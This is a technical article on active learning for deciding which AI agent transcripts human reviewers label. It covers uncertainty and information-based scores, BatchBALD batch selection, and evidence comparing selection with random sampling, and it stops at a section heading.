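# Choosing which model outputs humans should review: active learning, batch selection and coverage

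## The pool, the review budget and what the labels are for

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a method chooses the examples that people label, using information from earlier labels or from a model. The simple alternative is to label a random sample. Researchers first developed these methods for tasks such as sorting news stories, where text was easy to collect but labelling it took a lot of human effort. The output of AI systems now has the same imbalance. A language-model agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a browser or a code interpreter) leaves a transcript of what it did. A developer can produce thousands of transcripts overnight, but people still have to read them to learn where agents go wrong. Recent work on diagnosing agents increasingly relies on such manual reading, according to *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a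 tool for labelling transcripts step by step.

Agent transcripts take a long time to review. A failed run of the search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averages 73.1 messages and about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) needed about 20 minutes per transcript on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code, even though a model had already flagged the errors they were checking.

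### 10,000 transcripts and 200 reviews

Suppose a developer has 10,000 agent transcripts and can pay for 200 reviews. At the *Counsel* pace of 20 to 30 minutes per transcript, those reviews would take 67 to 100 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 3,300 to 5,000 hours.

Each transcript is an *item*, one unit that a person can review, and the 10,000 together form the *pool*. A reviewer returns a *label*, which here is "passes" or "fails". In other projects it might be "step 4 is wrong" or, if the item is a pair of answers, "A is better than B". The 200 reviews are the *budget*. A *batch* is a set of transcripts that go out to reviewers together, before any of their labels come back. To let a program compare transcripts, the developer turns each one into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers built so that similar transcripts lie close together. The developer may also use the labels to train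 a *reward model*, which scores outputs, and then use it to train another model or filter its outputs. Any method of choosing the 200 is compared with the *random baseline*, which is 200 transcripts drawn uniformly from the same pool.

A budget of 200 reviews covers fewer than 200 items if some items get more than one review. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge the work of computer-use agents, had three annotators read every transcript independently and two senior reviewers settle disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours. With three readings per transcript, the developer's 200 reviews would cover only 66 transcripts.

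### The loop

Most active learning on a fixed pool follows one cycle. With the running example and some arbitrary batch sizes, it goes like this:

1. Reviewers label 40 transcripts drawn at random.
2. The developer fits a model to those labels, for instance a small classifier that takes an embedding and returns a probability of failure.
3. The classifier scores the other 9,960 transcripts. An acquisition function, the formula for how much a label would be worth, turns the scores into a ranking.
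4. The method picks a batch of 40 and sends it to the reviewers.
5. The developer refits the classifier on all 80 labels.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out, which happens after the fourth chosen batch.

In the stream-based variant, transcripts arrive one at a time and the method must decide on each immediately, without seeing what comes later.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, described an early version of the pool loop. They considered a batch of one ideal, since every label could then inform the next choice, but used batches of four to save computation. They trained their first classifier with three positive examples, and when these were unrepresentative, the loop took a long time to find more.

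An unrepresentative first set of labels can permanently limit a classifier's accuracy. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta constructs a case with data in four groups along a line, with two large groups at the ends (45% of the items each) and two small ones between them (5% each). The first random labels will probably all come from the large groups. The classifier then puts its boundary in one of the small groups, and the loop keeps selecting items there because they look uncertain. It never selects items from the other small group, which the classifier gets wrong. The error settles at 5% however many labels are added, although a boundary with 2.5% error exists.

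The most common reason to stop the labeling loop is that the budget has run out. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. The loop ended for budget reasons in 39% of the projects. Another 30% stopped after testing the model on a held-out set of trusted labels, and only 12% used an algorithmic stopping rule.

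### Four uses for a label

The best choice of 200 transcripts depends on what the labels are for. The developer can use them to train a reward model or a pass/fail classifier, which then scores the other 9,800. Another use is to fine-tune the policy, the model that makes the agent's decisions, directly on transcripts that reviewers approved or on pairs that they ranked. The developer can also use the labels to find failures for engineers to study and fix, or to estimate the share of all 10,000 transcripts that fail.

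Finding failures and estimating their rate call for different samples. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 transcripts are failures, a rate of 3%. A random sample of 200 will contain about six. If the developer instead ranks the pool by suspicion and sends the top 200, reviewers might find 80, about 13 times as many. But 80 out of 200 is 40%, and the labels alone give an analyst no way to work out that the rate in the full pool is 3%. Estimating the rate requires a known chance of selection for every item. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a design in which each item goes to a human with a set probability, typically higher where the model is uncertain, and the expected total cost stays within the budget. An analyst can then use those probabilities to correct for the selection.

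The most suspicious transcripts also make poor training data for a classifier. Lewis and Gale tested this kind of selection on newswire titles, training classifiers to recognise ten rare topics. They compared labelling the titles most likely to belong to a topic with labelling those whose membership was least clear, and each method ended up with 999 labels. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of true members found with the share of assignments that are right, and runs from 0 to 1. The most likely titles gave 0.20 on stories about Burma and 0.48 on box-office stories, while the unclear ones gave 0.65 and 0.70. The unclear titles did better on all ten topics, though both methods did very poorly on one of them. Lewis and Gale had reason to expect this result, since picking the most likely members tends to bring in redundant examples and works worse as the classifier improves.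 They still thought that strategy was reasonable for a user who simply wants to see relevant texts.

If the developer fine-tunes the policy by imitation, only approved transcripts can serve as examples. Of the 200 suspects, 120 are approved, but these look more like failures than other approved transcripts do. A borderline case that helps a classifier place its boundary may be a bad example for the policy to copy.

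### Why choosing can beat chance

Suppose a score sorts 1,000 transcripts perfectly, so that every transcript below some unknown cut-off passes and every one above it fails. A reviewer labels the middle transcript first. If it fails, the cut-off is in the lower half, and if it passes, the cut-off is in the upper half. The reviewer then labels the middle transcript of the remaining half, and so on. Each label roughly halves the 1,001 possible positions of the cut-off, so about ten labels are enough to find it, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 positions.

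Random labels do much worse, because most of them land where the answer already follows from earlier ones. After *n* random labels, the cut-off can lie anywhere between the highest labelled pass and the lowest labelled fail, a gap that averages about 2/*n* of the line. Narrowing it to 1% takes about 200 random labels, against seven by bisection. To find the cut-off exactly, a reviewer must label both of its neighbours, and a random sample needs about 707 of the 1,000 for an even chance of including both. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels or log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. Dasgupta gives the example of a problem that needs a million random labels or about 20 chosen ones.

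The argument assumes a single cut-off, a correct ordering and labels without mistakes, and real pools rarely meet these conditions. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows how easily the advantage disappears. If the failures instead occupy a narrow stretch of the line, say ten transcripts out of 1,000, with passes on both sides, a pass in the middle doesn't show which direction to search. The stretch could be in about 100 places and each label rules out roughly one, so choosing which transcripts to label is hardly better than picking them at random until somebody finds a failure. Bisection then finds both ends of the stretch quickly. A developer looking for a rare fault is in a similar situation.

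Noise removes much of the remaining saving. *Two faces of active learning* describes worst cases in which even the best available classifier errs on a share ν of the items. In these cases, the saving falls from exponential to a factor of about 1/ν once the developer wants precision much finer than ν. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reports that exponential gains typically appear for fairly simple classes of classifier and under favourable noise.

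### Reading a comparison with random

Researchers compare a selection method with the random baseline by drawing two learning curves. Each curve plots performance on a test set against the number of labels so far. A vertical reading, at 200 labels, gives the difference in performance for the same money. A horizontal reading, at a fixed level of performance, gives the labels that each method needed to get there, and the ratio is the *label efficiency*:

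label efficiency at error ε = random labels needed to reach ε ÷ selected labels needed to reach ε

*STREAMLINE* (2023) gives a simple example of efficiency. If random sampling needs 200 labels and the selection method needs 100, the efficiency is 2×. An efficiency of 1× means the selection method saves no labels compared with random sampling.

Efficiency relative to random sampling depends on the dataset as much as on the method. In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tested uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples the classifier is least sure of for labelling, on two artificial datasets that differed only in how far apart the two classes were. With the classes far apart, random sampling needed about 1,000 labels where uncertainty sampling needed 200, an efficiency of 5×. With the classes close together, efficiency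 never reached 1.1×. On 21 real datasets, they found an efficiency of at least 3× wherever the final error was below 10%.

Their explanation starts from how much a label contributes to a logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs a probability *p*. The contribution is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 for an item on the decision boundary and is close to zero for an item the model is already sure about. A random sample contributes the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the pool. If the model's probabilities are accurate, that average lies between half the final error and the full final error. Dividing 1/4 by the average gives the efficiency of choosing boundary items over sampling at random, which is between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error). That is 2.5× to 5× at 10% error and 25× to 50× at 1% error. The derivation assumes very many labels and a well-behaved distribution,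 so we shouldn't expect 200 reviews to deliver the upper figures. Still, as a rule of thumb, choosing which items to label helps most when the final error is low.

The proportion of labels that selection saves can depend on the accuracy target and the error measure. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), an engineering study of car window seals, reports that selection needed half as many labels as random sampling to reach two levels of R², a measure of fit (15,000 instead of 30,000, and 20,000 instead of 40,000). Random sampling did not reach the next level within 100,000 labels, so the ratio cannot be calculated there. The best run with selection used about 76,000 labels but had a larger average absolute error than random sampling with 60,000, because selection had reduced the large errors and left more small ones.

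Chosen labels also need to be compared with a fair baseline. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how a Google team replaced about 100,000 training labels for detecting bad advertisements with 250 to 450 chosen ones. The larger of two models then agreed much better with experts, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) rising from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task, while the smaller model hardly changed. But the 100,000 labels came from crowd workers and the chosen ones from experts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better selection from that of better labelling. Random selection can be hard to beat when the comparison is even. *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 image classification methods in a uniform setting, and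 most of those that trained on labelled images alone were no more accurate than random selection.

Researchers can usually draw both curves because they already hold the labels for the whole pool and only simulate not having them. The developer with 200 reviews would have to use some of those reviews to draw a random curve and build a test set. *Activized Learning* (2011) makes the related theoretical point that learning something can take far fewer labels than verifying that one has learned it. Ten labels are enough to find the cut-off on the sorted line, but not to check that the line was sorted correctly.

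### From designed experiments to language models

Statisticians have long studied the same problem under the name optimal experimental design. They choose where to take measurements so that a fixed number of them gives the most precise estimates. Computer scientists came to the problem through query learning, in which a program constructs an artificial example and a teacher labels it. This works badly for text because, as Lewis and Gale observed, a person probably could not make sense of a text that the program made up. By the early 1990s researchers were filtering existing examples instead. Lewis and Gale applied this idea to a pool of 319,463 newswire titles and reported needing up to 500 times fewer labels than with random sampling. They advised caution about the figure because, on six of the ten topics, training on 999 chosen titles gave better results than training on the entire pool,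 which suggested that their training procedure was handling large samples badly.

Annotation projects were slow to adopt active learning. In a 2009 survey, only 20% of respondents had used it to support annotation. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 63 of the 120 people who had tried computational methods for coping with a shortage of labels had used active learning. But the organisers had written personally to about 600 people who had published on active learning, so the rise is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the recent projects still labelled the items the model was least sure of.

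Language models have changed both how items are selected and how they are labelled. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a language model supplies the first labels, ranks the pool, writes new items or replaces the annotator. The Google team had a model label every advertisement first, then sent experts pairs of similar advertisements with opposite labels. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one model labels the whole dataset, a second estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, and people correct the doubtful ones as far as the budget allows. For *SearchAuditor*, a model proposed stretches of a transcript where the error might be, and human annotators checked, moved or discarded each proposal.

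Xia and colleagues warn that a model that labels model-written text may reinforce its own tendencies. They also note that the budget then combines human time and token costs instead of counting labels. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a language model did all the annotation, reading each agent transcript in full, but the budget still covered only 96 records. The model rated its confidence as high for 38 of them.

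## Scoring one item: uncertainty, disagreement and expected information

The active learning loop needs a score for every unlabelled transcript. The simplest scores use the probabilities from one classifier, and even these can select different transcripts from one another. Suppose reviewers choose among three labels, and a classifier gives transcripts A, B and C the probabilities below. Bold marks the value each score would select.

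| | Passes | Wrong answer | Forbidden action | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | **0.02** | 1.12 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.50** |
| C | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | **0.54** | 0.06 | 1.44 |

*Least confidence* is 1 minus the highest probability. It selects C, whose most likely label has a probability of only 0.46. *Margin* is the highest probability minus the second highest, and here the smallest value wins. That is A, where a pass and a wrong answer are almost equally likely. *Entropy* takes every label into account:

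entropy = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

The sum runs over the possible labels *y*. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, and it selects B.

With two labels, all three scores rank the pool in the same order, because each depends only on how far the probability of failure is from 0.5. A developer who asks reviewers for "passes" or "fails" can use any of them.

### Uncertainty without disagreement

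Two transcripts with the same predicted failure probability can differ in how much their labels help a developer choose between classifiers. Suppose the developer has trained four classifiers and trusts them equally. For an ambiguous transcript, all four give a 0.5 chance of failure. For a disputed transcript, two give 0 and two give 1. Both averages are 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. But labeling the disputed transcript rules out two classifiers, while labeling the ambiguous one doesn't help the developer decide which to trust, because all four gave the resulting label the same probability.

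*Query by committee* scores this kind of disagreement. In one version, each classifier votes for its most likely label and the score is the entropy of the votes. For text classification, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used a version that keeps the probabilities:

disagreement = average over classifiers *c* of Σ *p*_c(*y*) log₂ [*p*_c(*y*) ÷ *p*_avg(*y*)]

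Here *p*_c is the prediction of one classifier and *p*_avg is the average prediction of the committee. The formula gives 0 bits for the ambiguous transcript and 1 bit for the disputed one. Vote entropy is a cruder measure. If two classifiers give 0.49 and two give 0.51, the votes split evenly and their entropy is 1 bit, although the classifiers nearly agree. The formula uses the probabilities themselves and gives 0.0003 bits.

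Bayesian statistics arrives at the same quantity by another route. The developer doesn't know the right parameters for the classifier, so the calculation starts from a probability distribution over them. A label is worth the amount by which it reduces the entropy of that distribution. Nobody knows the label in advance, so the calculation averages over the possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives step by step that this expected reduction equals

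information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, called this score BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. With four equally trusted classifiers it works out as follows:

| Four failure probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information gain |
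|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Counting classifiers gives the same result. Four equally plausible classifiers amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. Labeling the disputed transcript rules out two of them, which leaves 1 bit, so the information gain is 1 bit.

The rearranged formula also takes much less computing, because it needs one set of classifiers per round. Measuring the reduction directly would mean updating the distribution for every possible label of every transcript, or 19,920 times for 9,960 transcripts and two labels. However, *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that BALD was designed for labelling one item and retraining immediately, and the 40 highest-scoring transcripts in a pool may be near-copies of one another.

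### Labels that help with other items

Information gain rewards learning about the parameters, whether or not that knowledge improves many predictions. *Expected error reduction* measures the improvement itself:

error reduction for *x* = current expected error on the pool − Σ *p*(*y*) × expected error on the pool after adding *x* with label *y*

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 give a failure probability of 0 on 100 similar transcripts, and classifiers 3 and 4 give 1. On one unusual transcript, classifiers 1 and 3 give 0, while 2 and 4 give 1. The information gain is 1 bit for each of the 101 transcripts. The average prediction is 0.5 on every transcript, so the developer expects 50.5 errors. Labeling any of the 100 similar transcripts settles all 100 and reduces the expected errors to 0.5, while labeling the unusual transcript settles only that one and leaves 50.

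Houlsby and colleagues say these methods generally require a lot of computation. In the running example, each round would take 19,920 trial refits, each followed by new predictions for the whole pool. Houlsby and colleagues also say that a developer may not know in advance which errors matter or which items the classifier will receive.

A related score, EPIG, can be calculated from the four classifiers without the refits. It measures how much labelling an item is expected to reduce the entropy of the prediction for a target item, averaged over a set of targets. If the targets are the 101 transcripts above, EPIG is 0.99 bits for each of the similar transcripts and 0.01 bits for the unusual one.

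### Getting these scores from language models

A language model that grades transcripts gives a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can compute entropy from the probabilities of "fails" and "passes". Longer outputs need some form of averaging, because otherwise length would dominate the ranking. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.90 and a text of 100 tokens has 0.37. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) scored translations by their mean token probability or mean token entropy.

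Disagreement scores need several models. Lowell and colleagues built committees of ten models, training each on a random resample of the labeled data, but this took too much computing on their largest dataset. They also used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a single network on each pass, so that each pass acts like a slightly different model. The score is the share of passes that disagree with the most common answer.

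Another approach keeps the large network fixed and uses it only to produce embeddings. A small probabilistic classifier on top supplies the disagreement, and refitting it takes little time. Houlsby and colleagues worked out the information gain for one such classifier, a Gaussian process, which gives each item a score with a mean and a standard deviation σ. For an item exactly on the decision boundary, the gain in bits is approximately

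1 − *C* ÷ √(σ² + *C*²), where *C* ≈ 1.04

The failure probability is 0.5 whatever the value of σ, but the gain is 0 bits if σ is 0 and 0.67 bits if σ is 3.

Repeated sampling works even if the developer can't see the model's parameters or token probabilities. The developer asks the model for a verdict on the same transcript ten times and counts the answers. An even split suggests a failure probability near 0.5, but it can't show whether the transcript is ambiguous or disputed, because all ten answers come from the same parameters. The developer has to compare different models to tell ambiguity from dispute.

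The developer can also ask a large language model to pick the items to label, as in Bayer, Lutz and Reuter's *ActiveLLM* (2026). Asking for a confidence rating is simpler, but many items may get the same rating.

Miscalibrated probabilities distort all these scores. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the transcripts to which it gives a failure probability of 0.8 do fail. With two labels, uniform overconfidence doesn't change the entropy ranking, because it pushes every probability away from 0.5 without changing their order. Information gain is more sensitive to overconfidence. If two classifiers give 0.4 and two give 0.6, the gain is 0.03 bits. If overconfidence moves those probabilities to 0.12 and 0.88, the gain rises to 0.47 bits, so a slight disagreement is scored as a large one.

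Miscalibration does more harm when it is uneven. If a classifier gives a whole family of failures a probability of 0.01, uncertainty sampling will rarely select any of them, so the mistake persists, as in Dasgupta's four-group example. Reserving part of each batch for random transcripts gives reviewers some chance of finding that family.

### What theory promises

The *label complexity* of a method is the number of labels sufficient to bring its expected error down to ε. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke defines it separately for each target (the true rule that separates passes from failures) and each distribution of items, because the same method can save many labels on one target and none on another.

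The best-understood methods keep every classifier that fits the labels so far. The *region of disagreement* contains the items on which at least two of these classifiers disagree. In 1994, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed going through the items in turn and asking for a label only if the item is in this region. The remaining classifiers all agree on any item outside the region, so the method can infer its label.

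The favourable case is a threshold, where transcripts are sorted on a line with a single cut-off. The region is then the gap between the highest labelled pass and the lowest labelled fail, which covers about 2% of the line after 100 random labels. Only one new transcript in 50 falls inside it, so the next 100 labels are enough to determine the results for about 5,000 transcripts. Even if the method calculates the region only once, *n* labels are about as informative as *n*² random ones. Recalculating it after every label makes the saving exponential, as in bisection.

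Now suppose that failures occupy a single interval, which may be empty. If the first 100 labels are all passes, a short interval of failures could still lie between any two neighbouring labelled points. The region of disagreement is then the entire line apart from the labelled points, so the rule saves no labels. If failures fill 3% of the line, about 150 random labels give a 99% chance of finding one. Once a label reveals a failure, the region starts to shrink towards the two ends of the interval.

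With unions of intervals, the saving in labels depends on whether the target has as many intervals as the classifier allows. If a classifier allows up to two intervals of failures and there are two, the region eventually shrinks to their four end points. If there is only one, a second short interval could lie anywhere among the passes, and a short run of passes could lie among the failures, so the region never shrinks. Hanneke proves that when the target is simpler than the classifier allows in this way, a basic version of the rule improves on labelling randomly chosen items by a constant factor at best.

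Hanneke also describes a way round this problem. Suppose all the labels so far are passes. The method provisionally treats an unlabelled transcript as a failure. Because there is only one interval, any other failures would have to lie in the same small gap between labelled passes, so the method can infer passes for everything outside the gap. With two intervals, it repeats the step with more transcripts. If the labels contain no mistakes, a method built on this idea eventually needs fewer labels than any given method that learns from randomly chosen items, for every nontrivial target. This holds for any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible combination. But the guarantee concerns errors approaching zero, so it doesn't predict what 200 reviews will achieve.

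Mistaken labels weaken these guarantees, because a classifier that contradicts one label may still be the best one available. According to *Activized Learning*, a guarantee based only on the overall noise rate can't establish more than a constant-factor reduction in the number of labels needed.

### Where scoring fails and what helps

Some transcripts are ambiguous to people too. Houlsby and colleagues note that selecting by entropy can repeatedly pick items from noisy areas, where more labels add little information. Selecting by expected information gain is one remedy, as long as the classifiers model the noise. Giving reviewers a "can't tell" option also helps.

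*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested selection with real annotators who could decline to answer. The researchers hired nine or ten people for each of three datasets and had each person label 3,000 texts. Average accuracy was 74% on news topics, 79% on consumer complaints and 57% on film genres. Labels were correct less often for items selected by entropy than for items selected at random (66% against 71% on news, 67% against 72% on complaints and 50% against 57% on films). The differences are small compared with the variation between rounds, but they are in the same direction on all three datasets.

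The usual remedy for unreliable reviewers is to have several people label the same item. In the film dataset, a relabelling method called Incremental gave the best results, adding only about four texts per round, three of them with correct labels. A method that tried to find the best annotator for each text gave the worst results, adding about 28 texts per round, only 13 of them with correct labels.

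Relabelling can't help if everyone gives the same wrong answer. In the news dataset, no annotator chose the official label for 89 of the 3,000 texts. One of these texts was about currency traders' pessimism about the dollar. Its official label was "World", but nine annotators chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". The official label is arguably the problem here. Totakura and colleagues suggest letting annotators give a second choice.

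Outliers can also waste reviews. The unusual transcript in the earlier example had the maximum information gain, but its label would not have helped with any other transcript. Expected error reduction and EPIG both give such items a low score. Multiplying an uncertainty score by the item's average similarity to the rest of the pool also addresses the problem and takes less compute.

Messy pools cause the same problem on a larger scale. A pool of agent transcripts may contain many runs that crashed before the agent did anything, and a classifier may be very uncertain about them. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2026) note in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* that irrelevant items often get the highest uncertainty scores. They use EPIG with the relevant items as its targets, and put irrelevant items that reviewers have already seen in a separate class.

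They also found that a better score isn't enough if the embeddings are poor. When they trained embeddings without labels on increasingly messy pools, EPIG's accuracy fell because the embeddings captured more of the irrelevant variation. Updating the embeddings as labels came in significantly improved performance. They recommend waiting for at least about 25 new labels between updates, since very frequent updates take more computation and can harm the results.

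At the start of a project, the classifier has too few labels to produce useful scores, which is called the *cold start* problem. The standard remedy is to label randomly chosen items first, but experiments often start with more labels than a small project can collect. Lowell and colleagues started with 2.5% of the pool, which would be 250 transcripts out of 10,000, and Totakura and colleagues started with 500 correct labels. The developer in the running example has only 200 reviews in total. Bayer and colleagues avoid the problem by having a large language model choose the first items, and report significantly better classifiers than with traditional active learning when labels are few. Another option is to spread the first labels across the pool and use uncertainty later.

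Labels often stay in use after the model that selected the items has been replaced. Lowell and colleagues tested selecting items with one model and training another on them. In text classification, this beat random sampling in only 37.5% of cases. In the worst case, a network trained on product reviews chosen by a committee of another type of network reached 65.2% accuracy, against 74.1% with randomly chosen reviews. The obvious remedy is to select items with the model that will train on the labels. If the developer expects to replace that model, choosing items at random is safer for at least part of the labeling budget.

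### The record against random on text tasks

Lowell and colleagues also tested the standard arrangement, in which the same model selects the items and learns from them. They simulated active learning on four text classification datasets with three types of classifier, scoring items by entropy, committee disagreement or dropout disagreement. They averaged ten runs and compared the results with random sampling after labelling 10% and 20% of the pool. Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of the comparisons. At least one score beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of dataset, classifier and training size, but a developer has to choose a score before seeing the results.

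Results could vary widely even on a single dataset. One network that sorted questions into six types gained 3.7 percentage points over random sampling when items were chosen by dropout disagreement and 20% of the pool was labelled (79.8% against 76.1%). The same network lost 8.1 points with a committee and 10% labelled (62.8% against 70.9%). Selection was more reliable for tagging names of people, places and organisations, where it never did worse than random and gained at most 1.7 points of F1. It also transferred well between models on this task.

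Lowell and colleagues used models that predate large pre-trained language models. Totakura and colleagues used BERT, an early pre-trained model, and allowed 100 units of annotator cost per round for ten rounds, with more accurate annotators costing more. On news topics, the three best methods did not significantly beat random sampling at this budget (*p* = 0.08 to 0.13), although they did at budgets of 50, 200 and 300 units. BERT had little room to improve on this dataset, since its accuracy was already close to 89% after the initial 500 correct labels. On complaints, entropy did not significantly beat random sampling (*p* = 0.47), although Totakura and colleagues write that every method beat random sampling. On films, Incremental beat random sampling (*p* = 0.01). Plain entropy was not among the better methods on any of the three datasets.

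Flores and colleagues found even weaker results in translation. They fine-tuned three fairly small models, released between 2022 and 2024, to translate English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. They compared six selection methods with random sampling for each model and language, making 54 comparisons. With 100 labelled sentences, selection was significantly better in seven comparisons, and never by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality. They ran each experiment only three times and did not correct for the number of tests, so about three of the seven wins could be expected by chance. Results with 500 sentences were similar.

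To find out why, Flores and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 random sets of 100 sentences and checked whether more informative or diverse sets gave better translations. Eleven measures together explained only 5% to 15% of the variation in translation quality. Even this probably overstates their value, because eleven columns of random numbers would explain about 11% of the variation among 100 results.

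The order of the training sentences appeared to matter much more. Flores and colleagues took ten sets of 100 sentences and shuffled each one ten times. Differences between shuffles of the same set accounted for 53% to 90% of the variation in quality. If the choice of sentences had no effect, that share would be about 91%, so in some experiments selection could improve almost nothing.

Difficult sentences were also poor training material. Flores and colleagues grouped sentences by how well the model could already translate them, then fine-tuned it on 500 from each group. Models generally did best after training on sentences they could already translate fairly well, but the selection methods mostly chose sentences with low or medium translation quality. Mistakes in the reference translations might explain some of this. The team inspected the Filipino data by hand and found no such problem,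 but they did not check the other two languages.

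## Choosing a batch without near-duplicates

An agent that attempts the same task fifty times often makes the same mistake each time, producing fifty nearly identical transcripts. Scoring each transcript separately gives them all nearly the same score. If those scores are the highest in the pool, a batch of the 40 top-scoring transcripts will consist entirely of near-duplicates. Reviewers will then spend 13 to 20 hours on the batch and learn little more than they did from the first transcript.

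*BatchBALD* demonstrates the problem on a pool with three slightly different versions of each handwritten digit image. Labelling the ten images with the highest BALD scores (the information gain from a single label) in each round gave worse accuracy than labelling random images. In another experiment, on ordinary images of letters and digits, choosing the five images with the highest BALD scores was no better than choosing at random.

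### Joint information

The remedy is to score the batch as a whole. BatchBALD extends the information gain from one label to several:

joint information = entropy of all the labels in the batch together − average entropy of those labels under each classifier

Suppose the labels contain no noise, so each plausible classifier predicts every label with certainty and the second term is zero. Two identical transcripts each have an average failure probability of 0.146, so each carries 0.6 bits. An unrelated transcript has an average failure probability of 0.079, so it carries 0.4 bits.

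| Batch of two | Sum of the single scores | Joint information |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 1.2 bits | 0.6 bits |
| One copy and the unrelated transcript | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |

The two copies always have the same label, so reviewing the second adds no information. Adding up the outputs' individual scores counts the same information twice, so it favours the worse batch.

When labels are noisy, labeling a second copy of an output is still useful because the first label might be wrong. Suppose two classifiers give both copies a failure probability of 0.2 and two others give them 0.8. One label then provides 0.28 bits of information, and both labels together provide 0.46 bits.

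### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

There are about 10¹¹² ways to choose 40 transcripts from 9,960, so no computer can compare them all. BatchBALD builds the batch one transcript at a time:

1. Start with an empty batch.
2. For every transcript in the pool, calculate how much it would add to the joint information of the batch so far.
3. Add the transcript with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

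In the example, the algorithm first picks one of the copies, which adds 0.6 bits. The other copy would now add 0 bits and the unrelated transcript would add 0.4, so the algorithm picks the unrelated transcript next.

This works well because joint information is *submodular*, which means that it has diminishing returns. If batch *A* is contained in a larger batch *B*, adding a transcript *x* to *A* gains at least as much as adding it to *B*:

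*f*(*A* with *x*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* with *x*) − *f*(*B*)

For such a function, the greedy batch is worth at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best batch of the same size. With a batch size of 40, adding all 40 transcripts from the best batch would close the gap in value between the current batch and the best one. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each one alone sum to at least the gap, so at least one transcript must close 1/40 of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most 39/40 of the gap, and 40 steps leave at most (39/40)⁴⁰, or 36%, of the original gap. For any batch size, the remainder is at most 1/*e*, or 37%.

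The guarantee requires that an empty batch be worth nothing and that adding a transcript never reduce the batch's value, both of which hold for information. The budget must be a fixed number of items, and the algorithm must calculate the gains exactly. The proof of submodularity in *BatchBALD* also assumes that labels are independent once the right classifier is known. Reviewers can break this assumption if, for instance, their first verdict on a task influences their verdict on the next attempt at it. The guarantee applies to information about the classifier, so the batch may achieve less than 63% of the best possible accuracy.

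EPIG, which measures information about target predictions instead of parameters, isn't submodular in general. Suppose four equally trusted classifiers predict 0, 0, 1, 1 for one transcript, 0, 1, 0, 1 for another and 0, 1, 1, 0 for the target. Learning either transcript's label leaves the target's at even odds, but learning both determines it. A greedy algorithm choosing its first transcript would therefore give each of them a score of zero.

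On ordinary digit images, with batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while picking the top-scoring images needed 250. On a harder set of photographs, it reached 59% with 1,170 labels instead of 1,330. *BatchBALD* reports that the method does not work well on unbalanced test sets, and a pool with 3% failures is very unbalanced.

Large batches are also hard to score. The number of possible label combinations doubles with every pass/fail transcript, so the researchers calculated joint entropy exactly for about the first four items and then estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations. The number of bits that equally trusted classifiers can measure is at most log₂ of the number of classifiers, so 100 classifiers can measure at most about 6.6 bits. A batch of 20 unrelated, noise-free transcripts with even odds of failure carries 20 bits, which would take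 at least a million classifiers to measure. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes an approximation that needs less computation and aims for comparable quality.

### Cheaper ways to avoid copies

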